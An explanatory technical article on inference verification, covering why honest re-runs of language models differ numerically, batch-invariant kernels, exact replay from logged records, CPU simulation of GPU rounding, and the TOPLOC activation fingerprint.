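# Verifying AI model inference within a numerical tolerance

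## Why an honest re-run gives different numbers

Inference means running a trained AI model to get an answer to a prompt. Many people who use large language models rely on a provider, a company that runs the model on its own machines, and they cannot see what happens there. Inference verification is a family of methods for checking that the provider ran the model it claims to run. In the simplest form, a verifier runs the same model on the same input, using hardware it trusts, and compares the results. Two honest runs rarely match to the last digit, because computers round numbers, and they round differently on different chips and under different loads. These differences between honest runs are called benign noise. To allow for them, the verifier accepts any result that is close enough to its own, and the largest difference it accepts is called the tolerance.

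The reference configuration is what the provider claims to run: the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), the arithmetic precision, the software, and the settings for choosing words. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes why a provider might depart from it. A smaller or pruned model costs less to run, as does a quantized one, which stores or computes numbers with fewer bits. A provider may also slip its own instructions into the prompt to push the answers towards its commercial interests or a particular bias.

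Other differences come from mistakes. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that vendors serving Moonshot AI's model Kimi K2 varied widely in quality, and some reached only 61–72% similarity to a reference implementation on coarse statistics of tool use. The paper also describes a bug at Anthropic that for weeks kept the most likely words out of its model's answers, so that Thai or Chinese characters appeared in replies to English prompts.

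Cryptographic proofs of correct computation would make the comparison unnecessary, but producing one still takes far longer than running the model again. Ong and colleagues estimate that one such system, zkLLM, would need about 23 days to prove a single 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model.

### What the verifier replays

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of numbers often several thousand long, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes in information from earlier tokens (attention) and multiplies the result by matrices of weights. The vector a layer produces for a token is called a hidden state, and its entries are activations. From the last hidden state, the model computes the logits, a score for each token in its vocabulary, with higher scores meaning higher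 probabilities. A sampling step then picks the next token. Under greedy decoding, also called temperature 0, it always picks the token with the highest score; otherwise it draws at random according to the probabilities. The model appends the new token and repeats the process.

Inference has two phases. In prefill, the graphics processor (GPU) processes all the prompt's tokens at once. In decode, it produces new tokens one at a time, because each depends on the one before, and it fetches the model's weights from memory again at every step. It stores some intermediate results for earlier tokens in the KV cache so it doesn't have to recompute them. Ong and colleagues note that fetching data still slows decode more than arithmetic does, and much of the chip's computing power goes unused.

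A verifier avoids this bottleneck because the answer already exists. It can feed the prompt and the finished answer into the model as one input and read the hidden states and logits at every position from a single prefill pass. Karvonen and colleagues say prefill throughput is often three to five times that of decode. For each token in the provider's answer, the verifier then has the scores that the reference configuration gives to every candidate token at that point.

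### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store these numbers in floating point, a binary form of scientific notation. Each number has a sign, an exponent that sets its size, and a mantissa that holds its significant digits. More exponent bits widen the range of possible values, and more mantissa bits bring neighbouring values closer together. The common formats for language models differ mainly in how they divide their bits between exponent and mantissa.

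| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Step between neighbouring numbers just above 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 8 | 23 | about 0.00003 |
| fp16 | 5 | 10 | 0.25 |
| bf16 | 8 | 7 | 2 |
| fp8 (E4M3 variant) | 4 | 3 | 32 |
| fp8 (E5M2 variant) | 5 | 2 | 64 |

Inference commonly runs in bf16, which has the same range as fp32 in half the memory but less precision. Because of the step of 2 in the table, the order of addition can change a sum. In bf16, (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. In the first sum, 256 + 1 is 257, which bf16 cannot represent. It lies exactly halfway between 256 and 258, and the usual rule rounds a tie to the neighbour whose last mantissa bit is 0, which is 256. Adding the other 1 gives 256 again. In the second sum, 1 + 1 is 2, and 256 + 2 is 258, which bf16 represents exactly. Floating-point addition is therefore not associative, although in fp32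 both of these orders give 258.

GPU programs usually keep a running total in a wider format and round to bf16 only at the end, so their errors are much smaller than in this example. But two totals that differ only in the last bit of fp32 can still fall on opposite sides of a bf16 rounding boundary, and so round to values a whole bf16 step apart. Higher precision alone does not remove these differences. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, includes a short program that shuffles eight numbers whose exact sum is zero and adds them in 64-bit precision. Ten thousand shuffles produced 102 different totals.

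### Where the order changes

Most of the arithmetic in a language model consists of multiplying two long lists of numbers pair by pair and adding up the products. The adding up is called a reduction, and the GPU program that performs such an operation is called a kernel. To keep the GPU's many cores busy, a kernel may split one sum into pieces, add up each piece on a different core and combine the partial sums, so splitting the sum in different places changes the rounding.

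A common explanation for irreproducible outputs blames chance: the cores finish in an unpredictable order, so the partial sums arrive in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines show that this is mostly wrong for inference. The same matrix multiplication on the same data gave bit-for-bit the same result a thousand times in a row, and the kernels that a language model normally uses to compute its logits do not add in order of arrival. The variation comes from the batch. A server processes the requests of several users together, and the number of requests in the batch influences how a kernel cuts its sums. Given exactly the same set of requests, the server would return the same answers, but no single user controls what the others send, and a verifier who replays one answer a week later does not have that traffic to hand. (Batch-invariant kernels, which keep the order fixed whatever the batch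 size, remove this dependence at some cost in speed.)

The choice of kernel can also change the numbers. Software libraries have many kernels for the same matrix multiplication and pick one by rules of thumb or by timing the candidates. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), Cooper, Jeong and colleagues ran this kind of timing search on three Nvidia GPUs, the A100, L40S and H100. The search chose the same configuration on all three GPUs for only three of nine matrix shapes. For one shape, repeating the search on a single GPU changed the configuration it chose, because two candidates were almost equally fast.

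Even the same sequence of instructions can round differently on another generation of GPU, because the tensor cores, special circuits for multiplying matrices, follow rounding rules that Nvidia does not document and that change between generations. Cooper and colleagues measured the combined effect of hardware and kernel choice by running identical inputs through Nvidia's own library in fp32 on three GPUs. None of the seven test cases gave identical bits on all three. Where two GPUs differed, 88–99% of the output numbers were different, but by at most a few millionths of the scale of the output. In bf16 the rounding noise is about ten thousand times larger.

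Large models often need more than one GPU. Under tensor parallelism, each GPU holds a slice of a weight matrix and the system combines their partial results, so changing the number of GPUs can also change where the sums are split. Ong and colleagues also list the version of CUDA (Nvidia's programming platform) and the implementation of attention as causes of different results.

Replay itself also changes the numbers, even on a perfect copy of the provider's machine, because prefill and decode arrange the same mathematics differently. Thinking Machines describes an attention kernel that works in blocks of 32 tokens and processes cached tokens separately from new ones. With 80 cached tokens and 48 new ones, it needs five blocks, three for the cached tokens and two for the new ones. When the same 128 tokens arrive together, it needs only four blocks and splits the sums in different places.

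Mixture-of-experts models amplify these differences. Each layer contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends every token to the few with the highest router scores. When two experts are almost tied at the cut-off, a rounding difference decides which one runs, and the layer's output jumps. For *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated answers to 2,048 mathematics problems with Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in one software engine, then passed the same tokens through a second one. About 10% of the routing decisions differed, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer.

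The two engines' token probabilities also differed more than they did for Qwen3-8B, a model without experts. The KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions, was 0.0015, against 0.0006 for Qwen3-8B. When the second engine had to reuse the first engine's expert choices, the divergence fell to 0.00075, so routing explains most of the excess over Qwen3-8B. One engine was built for training and the other for serving, so a verifier who runs the provider's own software should see less disagreement. Some models with experts also cap how many tokens an expert may take from one batch. Karvonen and colleagues point out that the experts a token reaches can then depend on other people's requests.

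A re-run can also differ because the prompt has changed, which can look like benign noise but has nothing to do with rounding. Llama 3.2's prompt template inserts the current date, so when test runs by Cooper and colleagues extended past midnight, the model received different prompts on different days. Outputs for up to 37.6% of prompts appeared to diverge between GPUs, when none would have otherwise. A replay has to start from exactly the tokens that the provider's model received.

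### From a near-tie to a different answer

Most of these differences don't change the output, because the most likely token usually leads by a wide margin. This margin is the top token's logit minus the runner-up's. Under greedy decoding, switching GPUs changes the chosen token only if it reduces the margin by more than the margin's full size. Cooper and colleagues measured the margins and their changes in nats, the unit of natural logarithms. At a margin of 0.1 nats, the top token is about 1.1 times as likely as the runner-up. The median margin was between 4 and 19 nats, depending on the model. But about 1% of positions were within 0.1 nats of a tie, and switching GPUs in bf16 changed the margin by a median of 0.063 nats.

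A small chance of a flip at each token becomes a large chance over a long answer. Close to a tie, the share of positions with a margin below x is roughly ρx, with ρ between 0.06 and 0.17 per nat. Suppose ρ is 0.1 and every position shifts by 0.063 nats, half the time in the direction that helps the runner-up. The chance p of a flip at any one token is then about 0.003. The chance of at least one flip in L tokens is 1 − (1 − p)ᴸ, or about 95% for an answer of 1,000 tokens. A fuller version of this calculation, which used the measured spread of shifts, predicted divergence rates typically about 1.5 times the observed ones. Across three models and four benchmarks, 31–100% of problems received a different greedy answer on at least one pair of GPUs. The share of positions close enough to a tie to flip shrinks only in proportion to the noise, so ten times more precision means ten times fewer flips,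 and only exactness eliminates them.

After a flip, the two texts diverge because every later token depends on the ones before it. Thinking Machines gave Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" a thousand times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All thousand were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, they split over Feynman's birthplace, which 992 answers gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

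For a verifier this rules out the naive test of generating a second answer and comparing the texts. Past the first flip the two runs have different inputs, and their numbers are no longer comparable. Replay avoids the problem by feeding in the provider's own tokens, flips included, so that both sides compute each position from the same preceding text. What remains is a small numerical difference at every position and an occasional token that the verifier would not have picked. (With random sampling the two sides also have to share the random seed if the verifier wants to check the choice of token.)

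### How far reasoning models drift

Reasoning models write long chains of thought before they answer, which gives a rounding difference many steps in which to grow. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in their NeurIPS paper *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (earlier titled *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*). They ran two reasoning models and two ordinary ones, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on five mathematics and programming benchmarks, using greedy decoding. Each model answered the same questions in twelve set-ups, which combined two types of GPU (L40S and A100), two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 or 32. Nothing else changed within a given precision.

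The results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, show the pattern most clearly. AIME'24 and MATH500 are sets of 30 and 500 mathematics problems.

| Across the twelve set-ups | bf16 | fp16 | fp32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of accuracy on AIME'24 (percentage points) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| Average standard deviation of answer length on AIME'24 (tokens) | 9,190 | 5,990 | 0 |
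| MATH500 problems with diverging answers | 99.6% | 86.0% | 5.8% |
| Average position of the first differing token on MATH500 | 65 | 395 | 1,826 |

The 9% standard deviation in accuracy amounts to fewer than three problems, since the set has only 30 and each is worth 3.3 percentage points. On MATH500, nearly every answer diverged in bf16, but the same model's accuracy varied by only about one point, because different chains of thought often reach the same result. The share of diverging answers in fp32 is also uncertain, as the main text gives 2.2% and an appendix gives 5.8%. For verification, the third and fourth rows matter more than the accuracy, and they leave little doubt that an honest provider and an honest verifier will produce different texts in bf16.

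Near-ties cause the leading token to flip here too. In one pair of runs that Yuan and colleagues examined, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in the first run, while "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in the other. They also measured how much the leading token's probability varied before any flip. Smaller batches gave somewhat more variation than larger ones, and the A100 gave slightly more than the L40S. Four GPUs gave more variation than two on the L40S, but the trend was inconsistent on the A100. Precision had a far larger effect than any of these. On MATH500 with A100s, the variation in fp16 was about a seventh of that in bf16, close to the factor of eight expected from fp16's three extra mantissa bits.

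Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order of addition to thread scheduling, an explanation Thinking Machines disputes. The measurements by Yuan and colleagues remain valid either way, because batch size, GPU count and GPU type can each change the order without any randomness.

Their remedy is to compute in fp32. Using fp32 throughout doubles both memory use and running time compared with bf16, so they propose LayerCast, which stores the weights in bf16 and converts each matrix to fp32 just before using it. With LayerCast, fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged, and memory use was 34% lower than with full fp32. LayerCast reduces the noise but doesn't change the order of addition, and Cooper and colleagues still found diverging answers in five of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark they tested, on at most 0.51% of problems. It is also slow, because the GPU has to read the fp32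 copy of every matrix at each decoding step. A provider that serves bf16 to save money has little reason to adopt it, so the verifier still has to deal with bf16 noise.

### The two errors of a tolerance

A check with a tolerance is a statistical test. The verifier reduces the comparison to one number, which is larger when the two sides differ more, and rejects the provider's result if that number exceeds the tolerance. Karvonen and colleagues state two hypotheses: either the provider followed the reference configuration and benign noise accounts for every discrepancy, or the provider deviated in some way. The verifier can wrongly reject an honest run (a false positive) or wrongly accept an altered one (a false negative). Widening the tolerance makes false positives rarer but false negatives more common.

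Choosing a tolerance is harder the more the numbers from honest and altered runs overlap. For a single token they usually overlap a good deal, so Karvonen and colleagues average over many tokens before deciding. They evaluate their detectors at a false positive rate of 1%. At that rate, a service that ran 10,000 checks a day on an honest provider would raise about 100 false alarms a day.

Verifiers also have to choose which runs count as honest, because honest runs can't be identified from the size of the numerical differences alone. When Karvonen and colleagues ran Qwen3-30B-A3B with the Hugging Face software library instead of vLLM, the inference engine in their reference configuration, the results changed about as much as when a provider quantized the KV cache to fp8. Both runs used the right weights in bf16, but only the second saved memory by giving the user a less precise computation.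 A tolerance wide enough to accept the Hugging Face library would also have accepted the quantized cache. Karvonen and colleagues left the library out of the honest group, so a provider who used it in good faith could fail the check.

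## Deciding whether exact reproduction is possible

The verifier would not need a tolerance if honest runs gave identical bits. To make this possible, the provider can either switch to software whose rounding does not depend on other users' requests, or keep its usual software and record enough about each run for the verifier to repeat the same rounding. Both approaches have become much more practical since September 2025, but they require more from the provider than a tolerance does.

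### Kernels that ignore the batch

Thinking Machines got 80 different answers from a thousand runs of one prompt because the batch size varied. A short program in the company's post isolates the effect by multiplying one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as the top row of a batch of 2,048. The two results for that row differ by up to 1,669, in sums whose individual terms can reach a million.

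Thinking Machines rewrote the three operations in a language model that contain sums, so that the order of addition does not depend on batch size. For RMSNorm, which rescales a vector by its typical size, one GPU core always handles a whole vector. For matrix multiplication, the new kernel uses the same configuration for every batch size and never splits a sum between cores.

Attention is harder because, during decode, one new token may have to attend to many thousands of cached ones, and a single core would take very long to compute the whole sum. Ordinary kernels divide the cache evenly into as many pieces as would occupy the GPU, so 1,000 cached tokens might become four pieces of 250 under one load and a different number under another. Thinking Machines fixed the size of the pieces and let their number vary. At a size of 256, the same 1,000 tokens always become three pieces of 256 and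 one of 232. The kernel also lays out cached and new tokens as one sequence, so a token's sums are the same in prefill and decode. A verifier can then check a decoded answer with one prefill pass and expect identical bits.

With these kernels, all thousand answers were identical. The matrix multiplication ran about 20% slower than cuBLAS, Nvidia's standard library. In a test of the whole server, Qwen3-8B generated 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each in 26 seconds with vLLM's default settings, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with a better attention kernel.

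### What inference engines offer in 2026

The two main open-source engines, vLLM and SGLang, have adopted the idea. In LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), SGLang's developers recommended their deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility because it is slower. The mode also accepts a random seed for each request, so that answers repeat at temperatures above 0. vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance* still labels the feature as beta. The feature first required Nvidia's H100 generation or newer, but it now supports Nvidia GPUs from the A100 onwards as well as AMD and Intel hardware. vLLM's developers have tested it on models as large as DeepSeek-V3.

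Outside researchers have measured worse performance than the developers reported. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath et al., 2026) found that Thinking Machines' matrix kernel reached 194 trillion operations per second, compared with 527 trillion for cuBLAS, partly because the kernel doesn't use newer GPU features. The paper also showed that in SGLang, one user's request for deterministic output slows down everyone else in the batch, because the whole batch has to run on the slower kernels.

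Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, traced much of the slowdown in deterministic modes to their use of one conservative kernel per operation. Many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, but the engine's choice among them depends on the batch. Detent finds the few values through which the batch influences that choice, such as the number of pieces attention is split into, and freezes them at settings tuned for the expected traffic. Xin and colleagues recomputed the engine's log-probabilities in a separate training program with the same kernels and frozen values, and every one matched bit for bit. With the engines' standard settings, only 1.0–47.7% of tokens matched. A verifier who replays an answer makes essentially the same comparison.

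Other designs leave the kernels unchanged and control the shape of the batch. In most kernels, the order of addition depends on the batch's size and is the same for every row, so a request gets the same bits whenever the batch size is the same, regardless of the other requests in the batch. Gond and colleagues let the engine decode at full speed, then replay the latest tokens in a batch of fixed shape. The engine releases only the tokens that the replay confirms and otherwise goes back to the last match. More than half of requests needed no correction. *CoRun* (2026) describes a scheme that pads batches to repeatable shapes, and *BlockLock* (2026) reports the overhead of fixing the batch's shape in vLLM for two models with 8 and 14 billion parameters.

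| Measured by | Method | Cost against the engine's standard mode |
|---|---|---|
| LMSYS | SGLang's deterministic mode, one GPU | 34% more time on average |
| Gond and colleagues | SGLang's deterministic mode, 11 requests of which one needs it | 415 tokens per second instead of 931 |
| Xin and colleagues | SGLang's deterministic mode, four GPUs | 1.59–6.34 times the latency per output token |
| Xin and colleagues | vLLM's batch-invariant mode, four GPUs | 2.83–10.3 times the latency per output token |
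| *BlockLock* | vLLM's batch-invariant mode, batches of four | more than twice the latency |
| Xin and colleagues | Detent, four GPUs | 1.04–1.17 times the latency per output token |
| *BlockLock* | Fixed batch geometry in vLLM, batches of four | 5.4–6.9% more latency |

The rows use different models, loads and measures, so they don't give a precise ranking of the methods. But the built-in modes still have high overhead at scale, and the low-overhead alternatives are research systems that their own developers measured.

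At least one large developer, the Chinese company DeepSeek, has built exact reproducibility into its own software. According to its technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company replaced cuBLAS throughout with its own matrix library and wrote two attention kernels for decoding. The first keeps each sequence on a single core. The second spreads a sequence over several cores when some would otherwise be idle, but adds in the same order as the first. DeepSeek describes the decoding overhead as negligible.

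A more radical approach is to abandon floating point. Integer addition is associative, so the order of the additions doesn't change the result. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) reports identical bits on CPUs and GPUs. Its speed tests compare the fast version only with its own single-threaded baseline, so they don't show whether a provider could afford to serve a model this way.

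### Logging the rounding decisions

Batch-invariant kernels don't by themselves help a verifier whose GPUs differ from the provider's. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) addresses this problem for training, where an auditor has to repeat a long training run on different hardware. In its scheme, the trainer computes each layer in 64-bit precision and rounds the result to 32 bits. Results from different GPUs differ only in the last digits of the 64-bit number, so rounding usually removes the difference. Occasionally, a value falls so close to the midpoint between two 32-bit numbers that one GPU rounds it up and the other rounds it down. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded, and the auditor rounds the same way.

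The auditor can't copy every rounding decision. Suppose the exact result is very close to a 32-bit number r. The trainer's GPU computes a value slightly above r and rounds down to r, while the auditor's GPU computes a value slightly below r and rounds up to r. The results already match, and an auditor who copied "down" would instead get the next 32-bit number below r. So the trainer logs a direction only for values far enough from the nearest 32-bit number and marks the rest "ignore".

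This method exactly reproduced two training runs, for a 23-million-parameter image classifier and the 117-million-parameter language model GPT-2, on every pairing of three Nvidia GPUs. Exact equality also made disputes easy to settle. Both sides store hashes of the model at regular checkpoints, and a binary search through them finds where the runs first diverged.

The auditor needed only about 20 to 25 corrections per training step, but the trainer couldn't predict which, so it logged every value. For GPT-2, the logs were large, at about 20 megabytes per step even after compression. With the prototype, training also took 1.2–1.4 times as long for the trainer and 1.3–1.7 times as long for the auditor. If n values fall near a midpoint, a dishonest trainer can use the log to choose among 2ⁿ versions of the model that the auditor would accept, although all of them use the agreed data and settings.

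### Reproducing the rounding from records

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) needs far smaller records for inference. Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which researches the risks of advanced AI, and considers an agreement between rival states to limit AI development, under which a provider cheats whenever it is unlikely to be caught. A tolerance could let the provider hide messages in a model's output or add unreported work to a batch.

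Cankaya argues that today's engines are deterministic but not invariant. The same computation gives the same bits under the same conditions, and changing the conditions changes the bits predictably. The differences look like noise to the verifier because it lacks information about the conditions.

The tests used unmodified copies of vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers on rented Nvidia GPUs, with no determinism settings and prompts that were typically 10,000 tokens long. When Cankaya held the conditions fixed, repeated runs gave exactly equal log-probabilities and internal vectors, even on different cards of the same type. In one comparison of seven products, the H200 matched two versions of the H100 exactly, and two versions of the A100 matched each other. The A40 differed from the A100 even though Nvidia sells both as Ampere, so the record has to include the exact product name.

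Real randomness appeared only in kernels that use atomic additions, in which each core adds its partial sum to the total as soon as it finishes, so the order of additions depends on timing. Cankaya found atomic additions in certain kernels that unpack weights stored as small integers. Qwen3-8B in a 4-bit format called GPTQ gave varying results with one such kernel and identical results with vLLM's alternative kernel, Marlin. Kimi-K2-Thinking was the only model in the tests whose results did not repeat, and Cankaya traced this to its 4-bit unpacking as well. No record can make such a run repeatable, so exact matching requires a provider to avoid these kernels.

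For everything else, the provider has to record:

- the exact GPU product
- the model's weights in the format it serves
- how it divides the model among GPUs, separately for prefill and decode
- the versions of all software, including any kernels of its own
- the batch size at each pass through the model.

Of the factors that affect rounding, only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and the provider can record it as one integer per pass. If the engine mixes prefill and decode in one pass, the provider must also record each request's phase and length. Sampling settings and the random seed must be recorded too, though they are separate from rounding. The provider need only store a cryptographic hash of one late hidden state, not the activations themselves, since almost any earlier difference would change the hash.

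Only some software upgrades change the results. Moving from CUDA 12.8 to 12.9 left results on the A100 unchanged, while moving from 11.8 to 12.1 changed hidden states by 1–5%.

Replaying on a different GPU without correcting for its arithmetic loses much of this detail. Cankaya measured how much a mismatch in one setting changed the results, as a multiple of the ordinary difference between A100 and H100 results. A value near 1 means the hardware difference hides the mismatch.

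| Setting that differs | Prefill | Decode |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weight format (AWQ or GPTQ) | 26.7 | 21.0 |
| Implementation of attention | 10.5 | 5.0 |
| Batch size, 1 to 17 | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| Marlin kernel on or off | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Number of GPUs sharing the model | 0.90 | not measured |

A check on other hardware would therefore miss an unreported batch member, and catching one is a large part of the reason to require exact reproduction. Even a perfect replay can miss one. In Cankaya's prefill tests, the batch size stopped affecting the result for sequences above about 4,000 tokens, and in decode, neighbouring sizes such as 4 and 5 sometimes gave the same bits. Batch-invariant kernels make it easier to check which model ran by exact matching, but they hide the batch size completely, which removes evidence of what else the GPU was doing.

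A verifier replaying an ordinary engine exactly also can't take the shortcut of processing all the provider's tokens in a single prefill pass. Prefill and decode round differently in these engines, so the verifier has to feed in the tokens one at a time, using the recorded batch size. When Cankaya re-ran decoded answers as a single prefill pass, the batch size became undetectable even on the same type of GPU.

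### Simulating the GPU in software

A verifier may not own the provider's type of GPU, or may not trust Nvidia's hardware at all. For these cases, Cankaya wrote a program that reproduces each of the GPU's rounding steps on an ordinary CPU.

Most of the computation happens in the tensor cores. On an A100, the smallest unit adds eight products to a running total at once. It shifts all the values to the scale of the largest, truncates each to 26 bits, adds them as integers and truncates the sum to fp32. The simulator reproduces these steps with integer arithmetic. Other circuits approximate functions such as exponentials, and their results differ slightly from the correctly rounded values. Cankaya ran these circuits on every possible 32-bit input and saved the outputs, which fill a 4-gigabyte table for the exponential alone.

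The simulator also needs the order in which each kernel adds its partial sums. This order is public for CUTLASS, Nvidia's open-source kernel library. cuBLAS is closed-source, and Cankaya found no obvious rule for how it selects kernels, so he queried it for each matrix shape and built a catalogue of the kernels it selected. Each uses one of four addition orders.

The tests compared the simulator with real GPUs on Qwen3-4B, a small dense model, in bf16. With CUTLASS kernels, the simulator matched every number in the feed-forward blocks (the matrix multiplications between attention steps) on the A100, L40, L40S and H100, at all tested lengths up to 8,000 tokens. All 71 million numbers recorded from an attention block at 4,000 tokens also matched. With cuBLAS, the simulator matched the A100 and L40S at every length tested. On the H100 at 100 tokens, however, 37.9% of the outputs of one matrix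 multiplication differed because cuBLAS used a proprietary kernel that the simulator doesn't model. A pass through all 36 layers matched on the A100 for inputs of 32 and 250 tokens.

These tests processed whole sequences at once, as prefill does, so they don't show that the simulator can reproduce a long decode. The simulator also doesn't handle mixture-of-experts models yet, and most of the largest models are of this type. Cankaya inspected the code of one such model and found no arithmetic that the simulator lacks, so adding support for them looks feasible. Someone still has to find out how each new kernel or GPU rounds and model it separately.

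### How many CPUs the simulation needs

The verifier can check a random sample of the records. If a share p of the records is false and the verifier checks k independent records, it finds at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If p is 0.1% and k is 3,200, this probability is 96%, regardless of the total number of records.

Cankaya estimates the work needed to check 50 batches of 64 sequences, each 6,000 tokens long, from a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. Spread over a day, this takes about 44 trillion operations per second, or three large server CPUs. He expects the simulation to need at least ten times more, or about 30 CPUs. For the most demanding case, with 500 batches and sequences of 100,000 tokens, he gives 275 CPUs before the tenfold increase. This seems to assume that the CPUs run at peak speed. At the 60% utilisation he uses for the smaller case,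 the check would need about 460 CPUs, or about 4,600 after the tenfold increase. The estimate also leaves out the part of attention that grows with the length of the text, which matters most for such long sequences. The smaller check therefore looks feasible, but the larger one could take thousands of CPUs rather than the "tens to hundreds" in the paper's main text.

The verifier's 96% chance of finding a false record on a given day depends on how the false records are spread. The 3,200 sequences come from only 50 batches, so if a provider puts all its false records into whole batches, the verifier has only 50 independent draws. Its daily chance of detection then falls to about 5%, and it would need about two months of daily checks to reach 95%. Drawing single sequences from many batches makes the draws independent again, but on an ordinary engine each draw requires a replay at the original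 batch size, even if dummy requests fill the rest of the batch.

### When a tolerance is still needed

Exact matching works when the verifier knows the provider's whole software stack, receives complete records, and has either the same type of GPU or a simulator that covers every kernel in use. The provider must also avoid atomic additions. Under those conditions, the verifier doesn't need to choose a threshold, and an honest provider passes every time.

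One wrong version number in the record makes an honest run fail an exact check, and differing hashes don't show whether the numbers behind them differ in the last digit or come from another model. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) gives an example with a model that turns text into vectors. One software package gave the same bits for every batch on an x86 processor, but its results on an ARM processor differed by up to 0.00000019. An exact check would reject a vector with that difference just as it would reject a fake one, while a check with a tolerance would accept it.

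In a 2025 reply to the Thinking Machines result, Karvonen and colleagues agreed that a verifier can rerun the model and check for an exact match if the hardware and software are fixed and the kernels are batch-invariant. But real services mix GPU types, software stacks and custom kernels, and customers may want to compare providers who share none of these. Karvonen and colleagues expect statistical checks to remain necessary in those cases.

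Cankaya's simulator, which came out seven months later, weakens the part of their argument about GPU types, because a verifier with good records no longer needs the same hardware. The simulator doesn't help when a provider keeps its kernels secret. When providers are independent, an exact replay can confirm that each one ran what it recorded, but providers running different software will get different numbers, and somebody still has to decide how far a provider may differ from the reference configuration.

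## Hashing the largest activations: TOPLOC

A verifier that can't reproduce the provider's rounding needs some numbers from the provider's run to compare with its own. Activations work well because almost any change to the model or the prompt alters them, but they take up too much space to send in full. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B produces a last hidden state of 4,096 numbers for every token. In bf16 that is 8,192 bytes, while the token's text takes up only a few. The provider therefore makes a short record of the activations during the run, called a fingerprint, and sends that instead.

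Ong and colleagues developed TOPLOC at Prime Intellect, a company that runs AI models on many contributors' computers, and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. Their fingerprint takes 258 bytes for every 32 new tokens, while the hidden states would take 262 kilobytes, about a thousand times as much. The fingerprint, which they call a proof, proves nothing until the verifier runs the model and compares the results with it.

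### Why a cryptographic hash fails

A cryptographic hash function turns any file into a short string of fixed length, often 32 bytes. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single bit gives an unrelated one. Hashes therefore suit an exact replay like Cankaya's.

A hash changes whenever its input does, so benign noise in the last bit of one activation out of 4,096 can make an honest provider's hash look like that of a different model. Ong and colleagues therefore reject hashes of activations, including Merkle trees, which combine the hashes of many pieces of data into one.

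Rounding the activations more coarsely before hashing them doesn't help much, because some pairs of nearly equal numbers will still lie on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. Suppose each activation independently has a chance p of rounding differently when the computation is repeated. Then all n activations round the same way with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The hidden states of 32 tokens contain 131,072 numbers, so even if p were one in 10,000, the two hashes would match in only about two of every million honest runs.

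A locality-sensitive hash gives similar outputs for similar inputs. Programs use such hashes to find near-duplicates, such as copies of the same web page. One common version picks a set of random directions and stores one bit for each, recording whether the vector points along that direction or against it. Two vectors at an angle of one degree differ in about one bit out of 180, and two unrelated vectors differ in about half. The number of differing bits measures how far apart the original vectors are, so a verifier can set a tolerance for that number.

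TOPLOC achieves the same effect by keeping a small number of the largest activations and packing them so that the verifier can look up the value at any position it compares.

### Why the largest values are the most stable

Each entry of the last hidden state is a sum of positive and negative contributions from all the layers. The rounding errors depend on the size of these contributions. When large contributions almost cancel, the result is small but still carries their rounding errors, so its relative error can be huge. A large result carries errors of roughly the same absolute size, so its relative error is much smaller.

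TOPLOC compares the exponents and mantissas of two floating-point numbers. If the exponents differ, it counts a mismatch. If they agree, it takes the difference between the mantissas, which lies between 0 and 127 in bf16 because the mantissa has seven bits. The following table shows the effect of noise that adds 0.02 to values of different sizes.

| Provider's value | Verifier's value | Exponents | Difference between the bf16 mantissas |
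|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.03 | different | not comparable |
| 0.3 | 0.32 | same | 10 |
| 3 | 3.02 | same | 1 |
| 30 | 30.02 | same | 0 |

Ong and colleagues tabulated the exponent errors in real activations and found them rarer among the largest values, which is why TOPLOC keeps only those. Large values can still have exponent errors, because a small change can move a value across a power of two. For example, 3.99 and 4.01 differ by half a percent but have different exponents. If values are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, a relative change of 1% moves about 1.4% of them across a power of two.

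### Building the proof

As the model generates its answer, the provider collects the last hidden states of 32 successive tokens and joins them into one list, which contains 131,072 numbers for Llama 3.1 8B. The provider then picks the 128 entries with the largest absolute values and has to record the position and size of each.

TOPLOC stores the 128 entries as a polynomial, which takes less space than listing their positions and values separately. A position between 0 and 131,071 needs 17 bits, which computers usually store in four bytes, and a bf16 value needs two bytes, so a list of 128 entries would take 768 bytes, or 528 if the provider packed the positions as tightly as possible. TOPLOC treats each entry as a point, with the position as x and the value as y, and finds a polynomial with 128 coefficients that passes through all 128 points. The provider stores only the coefficients, and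 anyone who evaluates the polynomial at one of the 128 positions gets back the value there.

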